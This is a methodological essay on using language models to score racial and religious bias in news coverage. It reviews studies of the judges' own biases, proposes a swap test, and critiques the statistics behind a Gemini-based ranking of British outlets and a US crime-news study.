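Sunkavalli's essay study used related methods on real scores. About 60% of the variation came from differences between essays and their topics, 17% from how strict each judge was, 15% from judges reacting differently to particular essays or topics, and 8% from repeated runs. Averaging more runs therefore reduces only the smallest source of variation, and correcting for strictness doesn't remove judges' disagreements about particular essays or topics.

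Human scores can help set the right level of strictness. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to adjust each judge's average, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Before the adjustment, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human marks would have passed them. The adjustment cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that the human marks would have failed. Correcting the cutoff for racial bias could similarly fix the overall number of flagged paragraphs but leave many individual verdicts wrong.

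If all the judges make the same error, no statistical model can detect it from their scores alone. If every judge gives the paragraph about the hostel a 0, those scores count as evidence that the paragraph is unbiased. The mistake can be revealed only by a score from a reader who recognises the allusion.

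## Is the judge itself racially biased?

Language models learn from human writing that contains a good deal of prejudice, so a judge may have learned the same associations it is supposed to find in the news. Experiments show that many models respond to cues about race, but the direction of the effect varies, and most of the experiments used short invented texts instead of news.

### Missing bias and inventing it

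If a newspaper writes that a Black teenager "swaggered" out of court, a model that associates Black teenagers with aggression may treat the word as plain description and score the paragraph 0. A model that has learned to treat race as a sensitive subject may instead flag a neutral report because it mentions a Black teenager and a court.

GPT-3.5 may have missed political slant that matched its own. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had it label news articles as left, right or centre. It labelled left-leaning articles as centre more often than right-leaning ones, although the pattern reversed on some topics. On one dataset, it labelled 60.5% of left-leaning articles as centre. Lin and colleagues assume that these errors reflect the model's own leaning, but it performed poorly on the task, with an F1 of 0.26, so general inaccuracy could explain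 some of them.

False alarms are well documented too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services that screen online posts, describes a test in which 85% of sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled as hate speech. The effect varied between services and was small for some groups. GPT-4o mini's religious-bias labels on neutral stories look like the same kind of error.

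However, some apparent bias against a group comes from the choice of test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models on a standard collection of hateful and harmless statements. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and the collection included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

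In the same comparison, the models also missed some hateful statements. Hy4 Preview missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Hy4 also missed more statements about immigrants. For example, it treated a claim that more immigrants in government would ruin the country as legitimate comment on immigration policy, and newspapers print similar claims. None of the four models clearly missed more hatred of Black people or Muslims. This is reassuring, but the statements were much cruder than most news.

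All four models classified more than 95% of the statements correctly, averaged over hateful and harmless ones. A high overall score evidently doesn't rule out a large gap for one group.

### Names and dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest test of racial bias in text labelling so far. It uses more than 4 million judgements from 19 models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

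In the first experiment, the models read short introductions such as "Hi, I'm Tyrone", followed by two bland sentences about quiet evenings or routine. Each text appeared once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-, Asian-, Arab- or Hispanic-sounding name. The models answered 39 yes/no questions, such as whether the person was aggressive, intelligent or hireable.

The second experiment used 35 pairs of texts with the same content. In each pair, one text was in standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Törnberg wrote the AAVE versions by applying nine documented features, such as "ain't" and double negatives. The models answered 16 questions, most of them the same as in the first experiment.

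The table shows how much more or less often the models output "yes" for the minority name or for AAVE. A gap of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Question | Cue | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Black name | +0.012 | 18 of 19 |
| Gossipy | Black name | +0.019 | 18 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | Black name | −0.060 | 18 of 19 |
| Intelligent | Asian name | +0.043 | 17 of 19 |
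| Confident | Asian name | −0.036 | 18 of 19 |
| Poor | Hispanic name | +0.022 | 18 of 19 |
| Hireable | Black name | +0.031 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | Arab name | +0.076 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | AAVE | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Professional tone | AAVE | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | AAVE | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | AAVE | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | AAVE | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The effects of names are small. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group were statistically significant, and only one model had a significant gap on aggression for Black names. Törnberg also relies on the models leaning the same way. If 19 models leaned independently and at random, at least 18 would lean the same way less than once in 10,000 times. But these models read the same texts and names, and models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that probability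 suggests.

The names are also imperfect signals. The list of Arab names includes Rajesh, Arlene and Alain, and the list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, names that may suggest an older woman as much as a Black one.

The effects of dialect are much larger. Llama 4 Maverick rated the tone as professional in 94% of the standard English texts and in none of the AAVE ones. The model may be reproducing a convention, since many people use "professional" to mean standard English. The higher ratings for anger and toxicity are harder to excuse. So is the prison result, in which the same model classified 22% of the AAVE speakers as probably having been in prison, compared with none of the others.

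Hireability ratings show the opposite bias for names, with every model favouring Black and Arab applicants over white ones. Hispanic names made almost no difference. Törnberg suggests that companies trained their models to avoid a well-known kind of discrimination and overcorrected, but didn't address dialect because it is harder to audit. He has no direct evidence about the training, but the contrast shows that one test isn't enough, because someone who tested only names and hiring would conclude that the models favour minorities.

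These texts were not news, and no model was asked whether a text was racially biased, so the results don't predict which way a news judge would err. A judge that associates Black names with aggression could mistake a stereotype for a fact, but it could also mistake a neutral crime report for a hostile one. Dialect matters in news mainly because reporters quote people. If a judge rates a witness's quote as more toxic because of dialect such as "they don't bother nobody", a newspaper that quotes Black residents word for word could get worse scores than one that paraphrases them.

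### Would a check against human labels reveal it?

Törnberg argues that checking a small sample against human labels is unlikely to reveal these effects. The cues are subtle, affect many kinds of judgement at once, and rarely appear in models' explanations of their labels.

A small bias linked to names would be hard to detect. Suppose researchers check 250 neutral paragraphs about Black people and 250 about white people, and the judge wrongly flags about 10% of each. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the test would miss a gap of 1.2 points. Detecting that gap reliably would take nearly 10,000 paragraphs per group.

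Such a gap can still matter, because real bias is rare. If 3% of 10,000 paragraphs about Black people were biased, there would be 300 biased paragraphs. A judge that wrongly flagged an extra 1.2% of the 10,000 would add about 120 false alarms.

The argument is weaker for dialect. A sample of a few dozen texts could reveal a gap of 77 percentage points, as Törnberg's experiment did. But an ordinary sample of news may contain very little dialect, and an overall agreement figure wouldn't show that the errors were concentrated in the dialect passages. The human labels may also share the model's bias, since annotators' attitudes affect what they consider racist.

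### Muslims and violence

The best-known evidence of religious bias in language models is several years old. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violence. Asked to complete an analogy with the word "Muslim", GPT-3 gave "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. Describing Muslims with one of six well-chosen positive adjectives cut the violent continuations to 20%, compared with 13% to 15% for Christians without an added adjective.

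GPT-3 only continued text, whereas developers have trained current models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This training doesn't necessarily remove the underlying association. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites 2022 research in which models tuned against openly biased answers still showed bias when a prompt contained common Muslim names.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents a test designed for newer models. Each of the test's 1,200 prompts has a Muslim version and matching Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular versions, and some ask for a news-style summary of a neutral event. The abstract reports large effects, but the paper describes its numerical results as placeholders. The test design is useful, but the results aren't yet evidence that current models are biased against Muslims.

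Measurements from 2026 are mixed. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with white names, and ratings of aggression barely differed. But most models also rated people with Arab names as less warm and more emotional. An Arab name is only a rough proxy for religion, and an introduction about quiet evenings is unlikely to trigger a model's associations with terrorism, whereas a report of a stabbing might. Researchers who want to use a judge on coverage of Muslims will need to test it on crime and terrorism stories themselves.

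### Should the judge know who published the text?

A model's rating of a text can also depend on who it is told wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Science Advances, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 short opinion statements on 24 subjects, such as vaccination and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1, once without a source and nine times with one, such as "a person from France" or the name of another model.

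In the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, average agreement was above 0.9 when no source was given, but all four models agreed less when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 0.06 overall and 0.24 on international politics. Grok 2's agreement fell by 0.14 on international politics. Agreement changed by less than 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

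DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason. It gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese author to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 similarly went from 0.95 to 0 on a statement in favour of public healthcare when the author became American. The models were apparently judging whether the opinion suited the author. (The university's press release, carried by AlphaGalileo, mentions a drop of "up to 75 percent", which is an extreme case and not an average.)

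Agreement with an opinion is not a bias score, and Germani and Spitale didn't test publishers. Other studies come closer:

- *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models label political statements as positive or negative. They judged statements more positively with the name of a left-wing Austrian party attached and more negatively with the name of a right-wing one. In an earlier experiment, human coders had reacted only to the parties furthest from the centre.
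- *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which read images as well as text associate news brands with different levels of credibility. It covers only eight outlets.

Not every label has this effect. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of comments on news stories. People gave faulty arguments an average of 3.35 out of 5 when a label said a human had written them, and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings barely changed. However, the labels "human" and "AI" don't have the political associations of a newspaper's name.

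A judge can also be biased in opposite directions on different texts, which makes its average bias look small. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three leading models score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored files labelled "from Chen" 0.05 points lower than those labelled "from Sergey". But it scored the "Chen" version 0.35 points lower for a book extract and 0.24 points higher for an exam answer.

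A study of news can become circular if the judge's input identifies the source. The judge may score a paragraph higher because it comes from a tabloid with a reputation for racism, and the researchers will then report the score as evidence for that reputation. Suppose 2% of paragraphs are biased at both a tabloid and a broadsheet, and the tabloid's name leads the judge to flag another 1% of its paragraphs. The tabloid would look 50% worse than the broadsheet, even though their true rates are the same.

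The prompt should therefore leave out the publisher's name, as AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* also advises. Kuo and colleagues give the model only the paragraph. Researchers should also remove bylines, web addresses and phrases like "told this newspaper's crime editor", which may identify the outlet. A well-known article or a house style might still reveal the publisher to the model, so it is worth scoring a sample with the real publisher named, with a different one named and with none.

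### A swap test for a news judge

In a swap test, researchers score the same text twice with only one detail changed. Here are two invented sentences in which that detail is the group:

> Shopkeepers on Alder Street watch the till when **Somali** teenagers come in, because stealing is what they do.

> The **Somali** community centre on Alder Street reopened on Monday, a week after burglars broke in.

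The first sentence states a stereotype as fact and should score above 0. The second is neutral and should score 0. Neither answer should change if "Somali" becomes "Polish". A full test could work like this:

1. Write several hundred sentences for which the rubric requires the same score whichever group they mention. Make about half of them biased and half neutral, because a judge that gives everything a 0 would treat all groups equally.
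2. Have people from the groups concerned check that each version sounds natural, and record the expected scores before running the model.
3. Copy each sentence for every group and change nothing else. If the cue is a personal name, use many names per group, so that one unusual name can't decide the result.
4. Score each copy in a separate request, in random order, with the exact prompt from the main study. Otherwise the model might notice the pairs and make its answers match.
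5. Score every copy at least twice, to measure how often the result changes when the text doesn't.
6. For each group, count the biased sentences the judge missed and the neutral ones it flagged.
7. Count the individual pairs that received different scores, and compare this with the changes between identical runs. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did for Popov.
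8. Read the justifications for the pairs that differ.

The last step can show what went wrong. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but it described the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 got wrong for women but right for at least one other group.

Suppose the test uses 200 biased and 200 neutral sentences, with these results:

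| | Somali version flagged | Polish version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences | 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Neutral sentences | 10 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The judge detects a larger share of stereotypes about Somalis than about Poles, but it also produces more false alarms about Somalis. If it rated 10,000 news paragraphs about each group, with 300 biased paragraphs in each set, it would flag about 755 paragraphs about Somalis (270 correctly and 485 wrongly) and 337 about Poles (240 correctly and 97 wrongly). Coverage of Somalis would look more than twice as biased as coverage of Poles, although both sets had the same number of biased paragraphs.

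Measuring a small gap takes more sentence pairs. If swapping the group moves one score in ten by one level, researchers need about 1,000 pairs to estimate the average gap to within 0.02 points. A language model can write that many sentences at little cost. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used model-written sentences to test how models treat politicians, countries and companies, and the results closely matched those from real texts. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation with results from journalistic sentences about politicians was 0.93 in English. The study didn't test racial groups, so it would be sensible to include some real news sentences as well.

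If a judge fails the swap test, a clearer definition may not help. Wang and Song added a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The definition didn't list immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A rubric with a fixed list of groups could also widen the gap for groups it leaves out, so researchers should repeat the swap test after every change to the prompt.

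### When should the scores differ?

Elbouanani and colleagues count a changed answer as bias only if the text contains enough information to determine the correct answer. In one of their examples, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, so the claims aren't credible whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The sentence about teenagers and the till is similar because it presents stealing as a group trait whichever group it names.

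In other sentences, changing the group changes the meaning. If a columnist compares a Black footballer to a monkey, the insult draws on a long history of racist abuse, which it wouldn't if the footballer were white. A judge that gave both versions a 0, or both a 2, would treat the groups equally but misread one of the sentences. Similarly, a reclaimed slur can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from anyone else.

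A swap can also change whether a detail is relevant or true. "Police informed the Somali embassy" is reasonable to report if the victim was Somali. A report that officers stopped Black drivers at twice the average rate may be accurate, but it may be false if "white" replaces "Black".

Sometimes the rubric requires different scores for the same stereotype, depending on the group. The crime-news prompt asks about bias against marginalised groups, so a judge could reasonably flag a stereotype about Somalis and ignore the same stereotype about white Americans. Critics may object to that rule, but using a different model wouldn't change it.

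Researchers should therefore test sentences like these in a second set, separate from the main swap test, with a separate expected score for each version. A judge that passes the main test but fails the second has probably learned to ignore the group, and would miss bias that depends on who the target is.

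## Can scores be added up to compare news outlets?

A language model can be accurate enough to help an editor find biased articles but still too inaccurate to rank newspapers. Adding up thousands of scores makes the totals precise, but it doesn't remove errors in the same direction. If the model makes more of these errors with one newspaper than with another, the resulting difference in their totals will look like a difference in their journalism.

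### Thirty British outlets

The Centre for Media Monitoring is a non-profit organisation that studies how British media portray Muslims. For the Centre for Media Monitoring's *State of British Media 2025* (2026), it searched the websites of 30 outlets for articles from 2025 that contained words such as "Muslim", "mosque" or "halal". Google's Gemini 2.5 models then read the 40,913 articles and answered yes or no to five indicators:

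| Indicator | Articles with a "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Associates Muslims or Islam with negative aspects or behaviour | 28,455 | 69.5% |
| Leaves out context or a Muslim perspective | 18,183 | 44.4% |
| Generalises about Muslims | 6,980 | 17.1% |
| Misrepresents Muslim belief, behaviour or identity | 5,371 | 13.1% |
| Has a misleading or problematic headline | 429 | 1.0% |

An article is rated "not biased" if it has no "yes" answers, "inconclusive" if it has one, "biased" if it has two or three, and "very biased" if it has four or five. 16,570 articles were rated biased and 2,044 very biased, together 45.5% of the total. The Centre describes this as "nearly 50%" with "varying degrees of bias". Middle East Eye reported that almost half of the articles had a "high degree of bias". This is wrong, because two "yes" answers are enough for a "biased" rating, and the Centre states that it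 didn't assess how severe the bias in each article was.

The results for individual outlets varied widely:

| Outlet | Articles | Negative association | Biased or very biased | Very biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Spectator | 642 | 93.0% | 74.9% | 26.3% |
| The Economist | 123 | 90.2% | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| GB News | 1,446 | 84.6% | 68.4% | 15.6% |
| The Telegraph | 3,170 | 83.9% | 67.1% | 12.3% |
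| New Statesman | 248 | 79.8% | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Daily Mail | 4,812 | 72.5% | 53.4% | 7.1% |
| The Guardian | 3,110 | 65.8% | 44.3% | 1.2% |
| BBC | 3,244 | 49.3% | 26.9% | 0.9% |

The Centre concludes that the worst bias is a feature of right-wing outlets. This fits the last column, where The Spectator, GB News and The Telegraph have much higher figures than the rest. The column before it fits less clearly, because the left-leaning New Statesman has a larger share of biased articles than the Daily Mail, and The Economist has a larger share than GB News.

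### How the threshold shapes the total

The Centre doesn't publish how many articles had exactly two or exactly three "yes" answers, but both numbers can be estimated closely from its other figures. The five indicators produced 59,418 "yes" answers. If every biased article had two and every very biased article had four, the total would be 13,028 + (2 × 16,570) + (4 × 2,044) = 54,344. The other 5,074 must be third or fifth "yes" answers. At most 429 articles can have had a fifth, because only 429 had a problematic headline, so nearly all of the 5,074 belong to articles with exactly three.

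| Minimum number of indicators | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| One | 77.3% |
| Two | 45.5% |
| Three | About 17% |
| Four | 5.0% |

Requiring three indicators instead of two would therefore have changed the headline from "nearly half" to "about one in six".

The same figures imply that at least 7,878 articles, or 42% of those in the "nearly half", counted as biased only because they had a negative association and lacked context, the two most common indicators. The other three indicators (generalisation, misrepresentation and headlines) account for only 12,780 "yes" answers, and at least 9,162 of these must come from articles with three or more indicators. That leaves at most 3,618 for articles with exactly two indicators. There were at least 11,496 such articles, so at least 7,878 of them had only the two most common indicators.

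A short, accurate report that a court has jailed an Islamist for a stabbing could easily be one of them. It associates a Muslim with violence, and it probably doesn't quote any other Muslims. The Centre accepts that a negative association doesn't make an article inaccurate or prejudiced. If negative association had been left out of the total, at most 26% of the articles would have had two or more indicators.

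### How the Centre checked the model

For each of the model's analyses, experts rated a random selection of texts. They agreed with Gemini on 90% to 100% of the texts, with an average of 95%. The Centre also spot-checked the 2025 results and estimated a margin of error of 5% to 10%. It doesn't give the sample sizes, the agreement for each indicator or outlet, or the wording of the prompts. It also doesn't say whether the experts saw the model's answers before rating the texts, or whether the model's input included the publisher's name.

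The pass mark was 1.25 times the accuracy of random guessing, where the guesses contain each answer as often as the real data do. With p as the share of "yes" answers, this is:

pass mark = 1.25 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

For missing context, the pass mark is 1.25 × (0.444² + 0.556²), or 63%, which is very low for a study that ranks newspapers. The experts rated only as many texts as were needed for an 80% chance of showing that the model beat this mark. If the researchers expected the model to be right 95% of the time, about a dozen texts would have been enough.

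For headlines, the same formula gives a pass mark of 1.25 × (0.0105² + 0.9895²), or 122%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, yet the Centre reports that every test passed. The researchers may have tested the headline indicator on a sample with a much higher share of problematic headlines, which would make the pass mark achievable. But such a test would show little about how often the model wrongly flags ordinary headlines.

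Errors in the five answers can also add up. Suppose that each answer is right 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. An article that deserves one "yes" would have an 18% chance of receiving at least two and being labelled as biased, while an article that deserves two would have an 8% chance of receiving fewer.

Wang and colleagues developed the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector, for which research assistants regularly review samples of the model's labels. Regular review suits a monitor that publishes results year after year, because a one-time check can't catch problems that start with a later model or a new kind of story.

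### A score for volume and rate

The Centre also ranks outlets by a score that multiplies the number of articles with a problem by the percentage of the outlet's articles that have it. With N as the outlet's total number of articles and r as the rate, the number of articles with the problem is N × r, so:

score = (N × r) × r = N × r²

The ranking for very biased articles considers both their number and their rate, so that large outlets aren't overlooked because their rate is low, or small ones because they publish few articles. The Telegraph comes first, with 391 very biased articles at a rate of 12.3%, and The Spectator is second, with 169 at 26.3%.

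But the BBC scores 787 for negative associations and The Spectator 555, although the BBC has the lowest rate of all 30 outlets and The Spectator has the highest. The BBC scores higher because it published five times as many articles. In one chapter, the Centre describes the score as accounting for audience reach and prominence, but the formula includes neither. Separate columns for volume and rate would be easier to understand, and readership figures would be a better basis for claims about influence.

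### The publishers' objections

The Centre wants regulators to introduce consequences for persistent bias, so its rankings could matter a great deal to publishers. *Publishers hit back at report claiming it is ‘open season’ on Muslims* (Ponsford, 2026), in the trade publication Press Gazette, collected some of their responses. Michael Gove, the editor of The Spectator, said the Centre existed to "shut down open debate". GB News said the Centre relied on subjective interpretations of bias to serve its own agenda. Both also criticised its connection to the Muslim Council of Britain, which founded it, though the Centre calls itself independent. A campaign group's motives are a good reason to check its work, but they don't show that any particular score is wrong.

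The scores are hard to check because the articles behind them aren't public. Ponsford asked for a full list of links to the most negative or biased articles, but the Centre said it couldn't provide one because language models had done the research. This is a poor explanation, because the totals require a record of the five answers for each article, and the Centre had the web addresses. A list of the 2,044 very biased articles would let editors dispute individual decisions and researchers calculate an error rate for each outlet.

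One of the Centre's examples is convincing. A GB News headline quoted an Australian imam's words "Burn their houses!" and described his sermon after the Bondi Beach terror attack as a rallying cry to Muslims. Ponsford notes that the story explained that the imam was denouncing the extremists responsible, but a reader who saw only the headline could have thought he was calling for more violence.

The most detailed criticism predates the report. In *Bad Faith Actor*, published by the think tank Policy Exchange in 2025, Gilligan and Perry examined the Centre's 2021 study of British media. They noted that its three worst "offenders" for negative coverage were the news agencies AFP, Reuters and Associated Press, which mostly publish plain factual reports. They also noted that, under the Centre's rules, an account of an Islamist terror attack could be "not biased" only if it didn't mention the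 attacker's faith.

This is still true of the 2026 rules, although one "yes" now makes an article inconclusive rather than biased. That weakens the objection, but many articles have only a negative association and missing context, which suggests that the objection still matters.

Gilligan and Perry also object to treating statements by public figures as evidence of media bias. In its examples, the 2026 report reasonably distinguishes between endorsing such statements and challenging them. When Donald Trump claimed that London wanted to adopt sharia law, the Centre criticised the Daily Express for endorsing the claim and praised Metro for calling it false in the headline. But without the prompts, readers can't tell whether Gemini was instructed to make the same distinction in the other 40,000 articles.

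Their other main objection is that comment pieces are meant to express a point of view. The Centre replies that repeated comment pieces form an editorial pattern that influences how readers see Muslims. That is a good reason to study comment pieces, but not to combine them with news in a single figure. The Spectator publishes mostly opinion and Reuters mostly news, so some of the gap between their scores reflects the kind of writing they publish. Separate figures for news and comment would show how much of the gap this explains.

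Comparing results over time is also risky. According to Gilligan and Perry, the 2021 study found negative associations in 60% of articles and classed 14% as biased or very biased. The 2026 figures are 70% and 45.5%. The share of biased articles is unlikely to have more than tripled while negative associations rose so little, so most of that increase probably comes from changes in the method. The Centre warns that the two studies aren't directly comparable, but still suggests that coverage has become more negative. It could test this by having Gemini score the older articles.

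### The Centre's case

The Centre argues that the wide differences between outlets show biased coverage is a choice. The BBC published more than 3,000 of the articles and still had one of the lowest rates of bias, so a large news organisation can cover Muslims without doing badly on these indicators.

The argument is more convincing when outlets cover the same event. In coverage from the days after the Bondi Beach attack, the Centre classed 51.8% of articles at The Telegraph as biased, 48.2% at GB News and 17.7% at the Daily Mail. The subject was the same for all three, so it can't explain the difference. But the samples were small (at GB News, the Centre classed 13 of about 27 articles as biased), and the outlets may have published different proportions of news and comment.

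Individual articles can also show how outlets differ. In covering Eid al-Fitr, the BBC quoted people celebrating in Bradford, while The Spectator quoted no Muslims and questioned why the prime minister and other public figures were sending Eid greetings. Readers may disagree about whether The Spectator's article is biased, but they can read it and judge.

*BBC bias*, an opinion article in Middle East Eye, defends the Centre by arguing that Policy Exchange failed to challenge the Centre's main findings on the Gaza war. Those findings come from a different study, so the defence has little bearing on the 2026 scores.

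Faisal Hanif, the lead researcher, said at the launch that some right-wing publications were "almost actively campaigning against Muslims". *Exposed* (Hanif, 2026) adds that the press emphasises the faith of Muslim suspects and leaves out the faith of Muslim victims. The Centre's collection of articles isn't suitable for testing this second claim. A story about a Muslim victim that doesn't mention religion may contain none of the search words, so the stories that would support the claim may be missing from the data. To test it, researchers would have to start from a list of crimes and check how each newspaper described the people involved.

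### Five American outlets

Kuo and colleagues used their scores to compare American crime reporting by The Daily Beast, CNN, Newsweek, The Washington Times and Fox News between 2013 and 2023. The Daily Beast had the highest average bias score across the 552,883 paragraphs, followed by Newsweek. The differences between The Daily Beast and each of the other outlets were statistically significant, and none of the five showed a significant trend over time.

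The yearly figures are less stable than this ranking suggests. The share of Newsweek's coverage with biased language rose from 0% in 2013 to 8.35% in 2014 and was higher than The Daily Beast's in five of the eleven years. Some of the yearly samples may have been very small, but Kuo and colleagues don't publish the number of articles from each outlet.

The significance tests may also overstate the evidence. Paragraphs from one article share an author, a subject and often the same quotations, so 18 paragraphs from a single story provide less information than 18 from different stories. If the correlation between scores in the same article were 0.1, the 552,883 paragraphs would provide only as much information as about 205,000 independent ones (552,883 / (1 + 17 × 0.1)). The differences might well remain significant, but a test should account for the correlation. No significance test on the scores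 alone can show whether the judge made more mistakes with one outlet than with another.

The Daily Beast comes out as the most racially biased outlet, which is surprising because it is at the liberal end of the selection. It may cover racism more often and so quote more prejudice, which the study counts as biased language. Or its writers may use more colourful language, which the model may wrongly score as biased. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations from prejudice among its journalists.

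### What happened during the protests

Kuo and colleagues also found that biased coverage in several states peaked during protests over police killings. In Missouri, the share of paragraphs with biased language rose from 1.58% in 2013 to 7.70% in 2014, the year of the Ferguson protests. In Louisiana, it rose from 1.91% in 2015 to 5.20% in 2016, when people protested in Baton Rouge.

In Minnesota, by contrast, the number of articles with biased language rose from 9 in 2019 to 32 in 2020, the year of the George Floyd protests, but the share of paragraphs with such language fell slightly, from 3.56% to 3.25%. A chart of article counts alone would be misleading, because the 2020 peak seems to come from a large increase in coverage, not from more bias in the average paragraph.

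Reported bias could explain much of the rise in Missouri and Louisiana, because reporters who cover such protests quote many angry remarks about race. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of flagged paragraphs from before and during the protests and have people record whether the bias was in the journalist's own words, in a quotation the article endorsed or in one it challenged. If most of the rise came from quotations the articles challenged, calling it biased journalism would be misleading.

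The study confuses articles with paragraphs, which makes these results harder to interpret. If the yearly rates given for "articles" were for paragraphs, there would be about 14,000 biased paragraphs, or three for each of the 4,666 articles in the count by state, which is plausible. But that wouldn't explain why, for Missouri in 2013, one table lists no articles with biased language and another lists 1.58% of paragraphs with it. Kuo and colleagues would need to publish the underlying counts to settle the matter.

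### Why the accuracy figures can't apply to every paragraph

GPT-4o mini's agreement with human annotators gives a rough idea of how many of the flagged paragraphs were really biased. It gave a different score from the annotators for 7.5% of the paragraphs in the test, and the earlier estimate from kappa suggests that about 16% of those paragraphs were biased. If half of the disagreements were missed bias and half were false alarms, then:

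- **Sensitivity**, the share of biased paragraphs the model flags, is 1 − 0.0375 / 0.16, or about 0.77.
- **Specificity**, the share of unbiased paragraphs it leaves unflagged, is 1 − 0.0375 / 0.84, or about 0.955.

A model with a specificity of 0.955 wrongly flags 4.5% of unbiased paragraphs, so it would flag about 24,900 of the 552,883 paragraphs even if none were biased. That is more than the total number that were flagged as having biased language, which was roughly 13,800 (about 2.5%, using the average of the yearly rates).

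The error rates from the test therefore can't apply to the whole collection. The mismatch would be even larger if false alarms were more common than misses, as the published figures suggest. It probably arose because the test contained many difficult paragraphs. Most crime reporting consists of sentences about dates, charges and court hearings that no reasonable judge would flag, so the model's specificity should be higher for ordinary news. It must be at least 0.975, because otherwise the false alarm rate would exceed 2.5%.

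That still leaves a wide range of possibilities. The table shows what a flagged share of 2.5% would mean at different levels of specificity, assuming a sensitivity of 0.77.

| Specificity | Paragraphs that are really biased | Flagged paragraphs that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.980 | 0.7% | 79% |
| 0.990 | 2.0% | 39% |
| 0.995 | 2.6% | 19% |

Raising the assumed specificity by only 1.5 percentage points, from 0.980 to 0.995, makes the estimated real amount of bias almost four times as large. An agreement rate of 92.5%, measured on a sample with an unusual share of biased paragraphs, isn't enough to tell which row is right.

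### Correcting the total

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the real share of biased texts from the share it flags. The flagged texts consist of biased texts that the judge caught and unbiased ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = (real share × sensitivity) + ((1 − real share) × (1 − specificity))

Solving for the real share gives a formula that epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

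real share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the estimated error rates for crime news, the share of biased paragraphs comes out as (0.025 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.955 − 1), or about −2.8%. A share can't be negative, so this is another sign that the error rates don't fit the collection.

The correction is much smaller when a problem is common. Suppose Gemini's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95 for every indicator in the British study. The share of articles with a negative association would change only from 69.5% to 71.7%, and the share with missing context from 44.4% to 43.8%. But misrepresentation would fall from 13.1% to 9.0%, and the share of problematic headlines would fall below zero. Gemini's errors therefore affect the Centre's figures for the two common indicators less than those for the rarer ones, although critics may still reject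 what these indicators measure.

If the judge made errors at the same rates for every outlet, the outlets would look more alike than they are. For example, if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, correcting for these errors would lower the estimated rate of misrepresentation from 36.3% to 34.8% at The Spectator and from 6.4% to 1.6% at the BBC. The correction would strengthen the Centre's claim that outlets differ greatly.

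The formula fails when error rates differ by outlet. For example, two newspapers of equal size might each have 2% biased paragraphs, and the judge might have a sensitivity of 0.80 for both. The first newspaper often quotes racist remarks to criticise them, and the judge sometimes mistakes these quotations for bias, which lowers its specificity to 0.980. The judge's specificity for the second newspaper is 0.995. A test on both newspapers combined would give a specificity of 0.9875.

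| | First newspaper | Second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Really biased | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged by the judge | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Corrected with the combined error rates | 2.9% | 1.1% |

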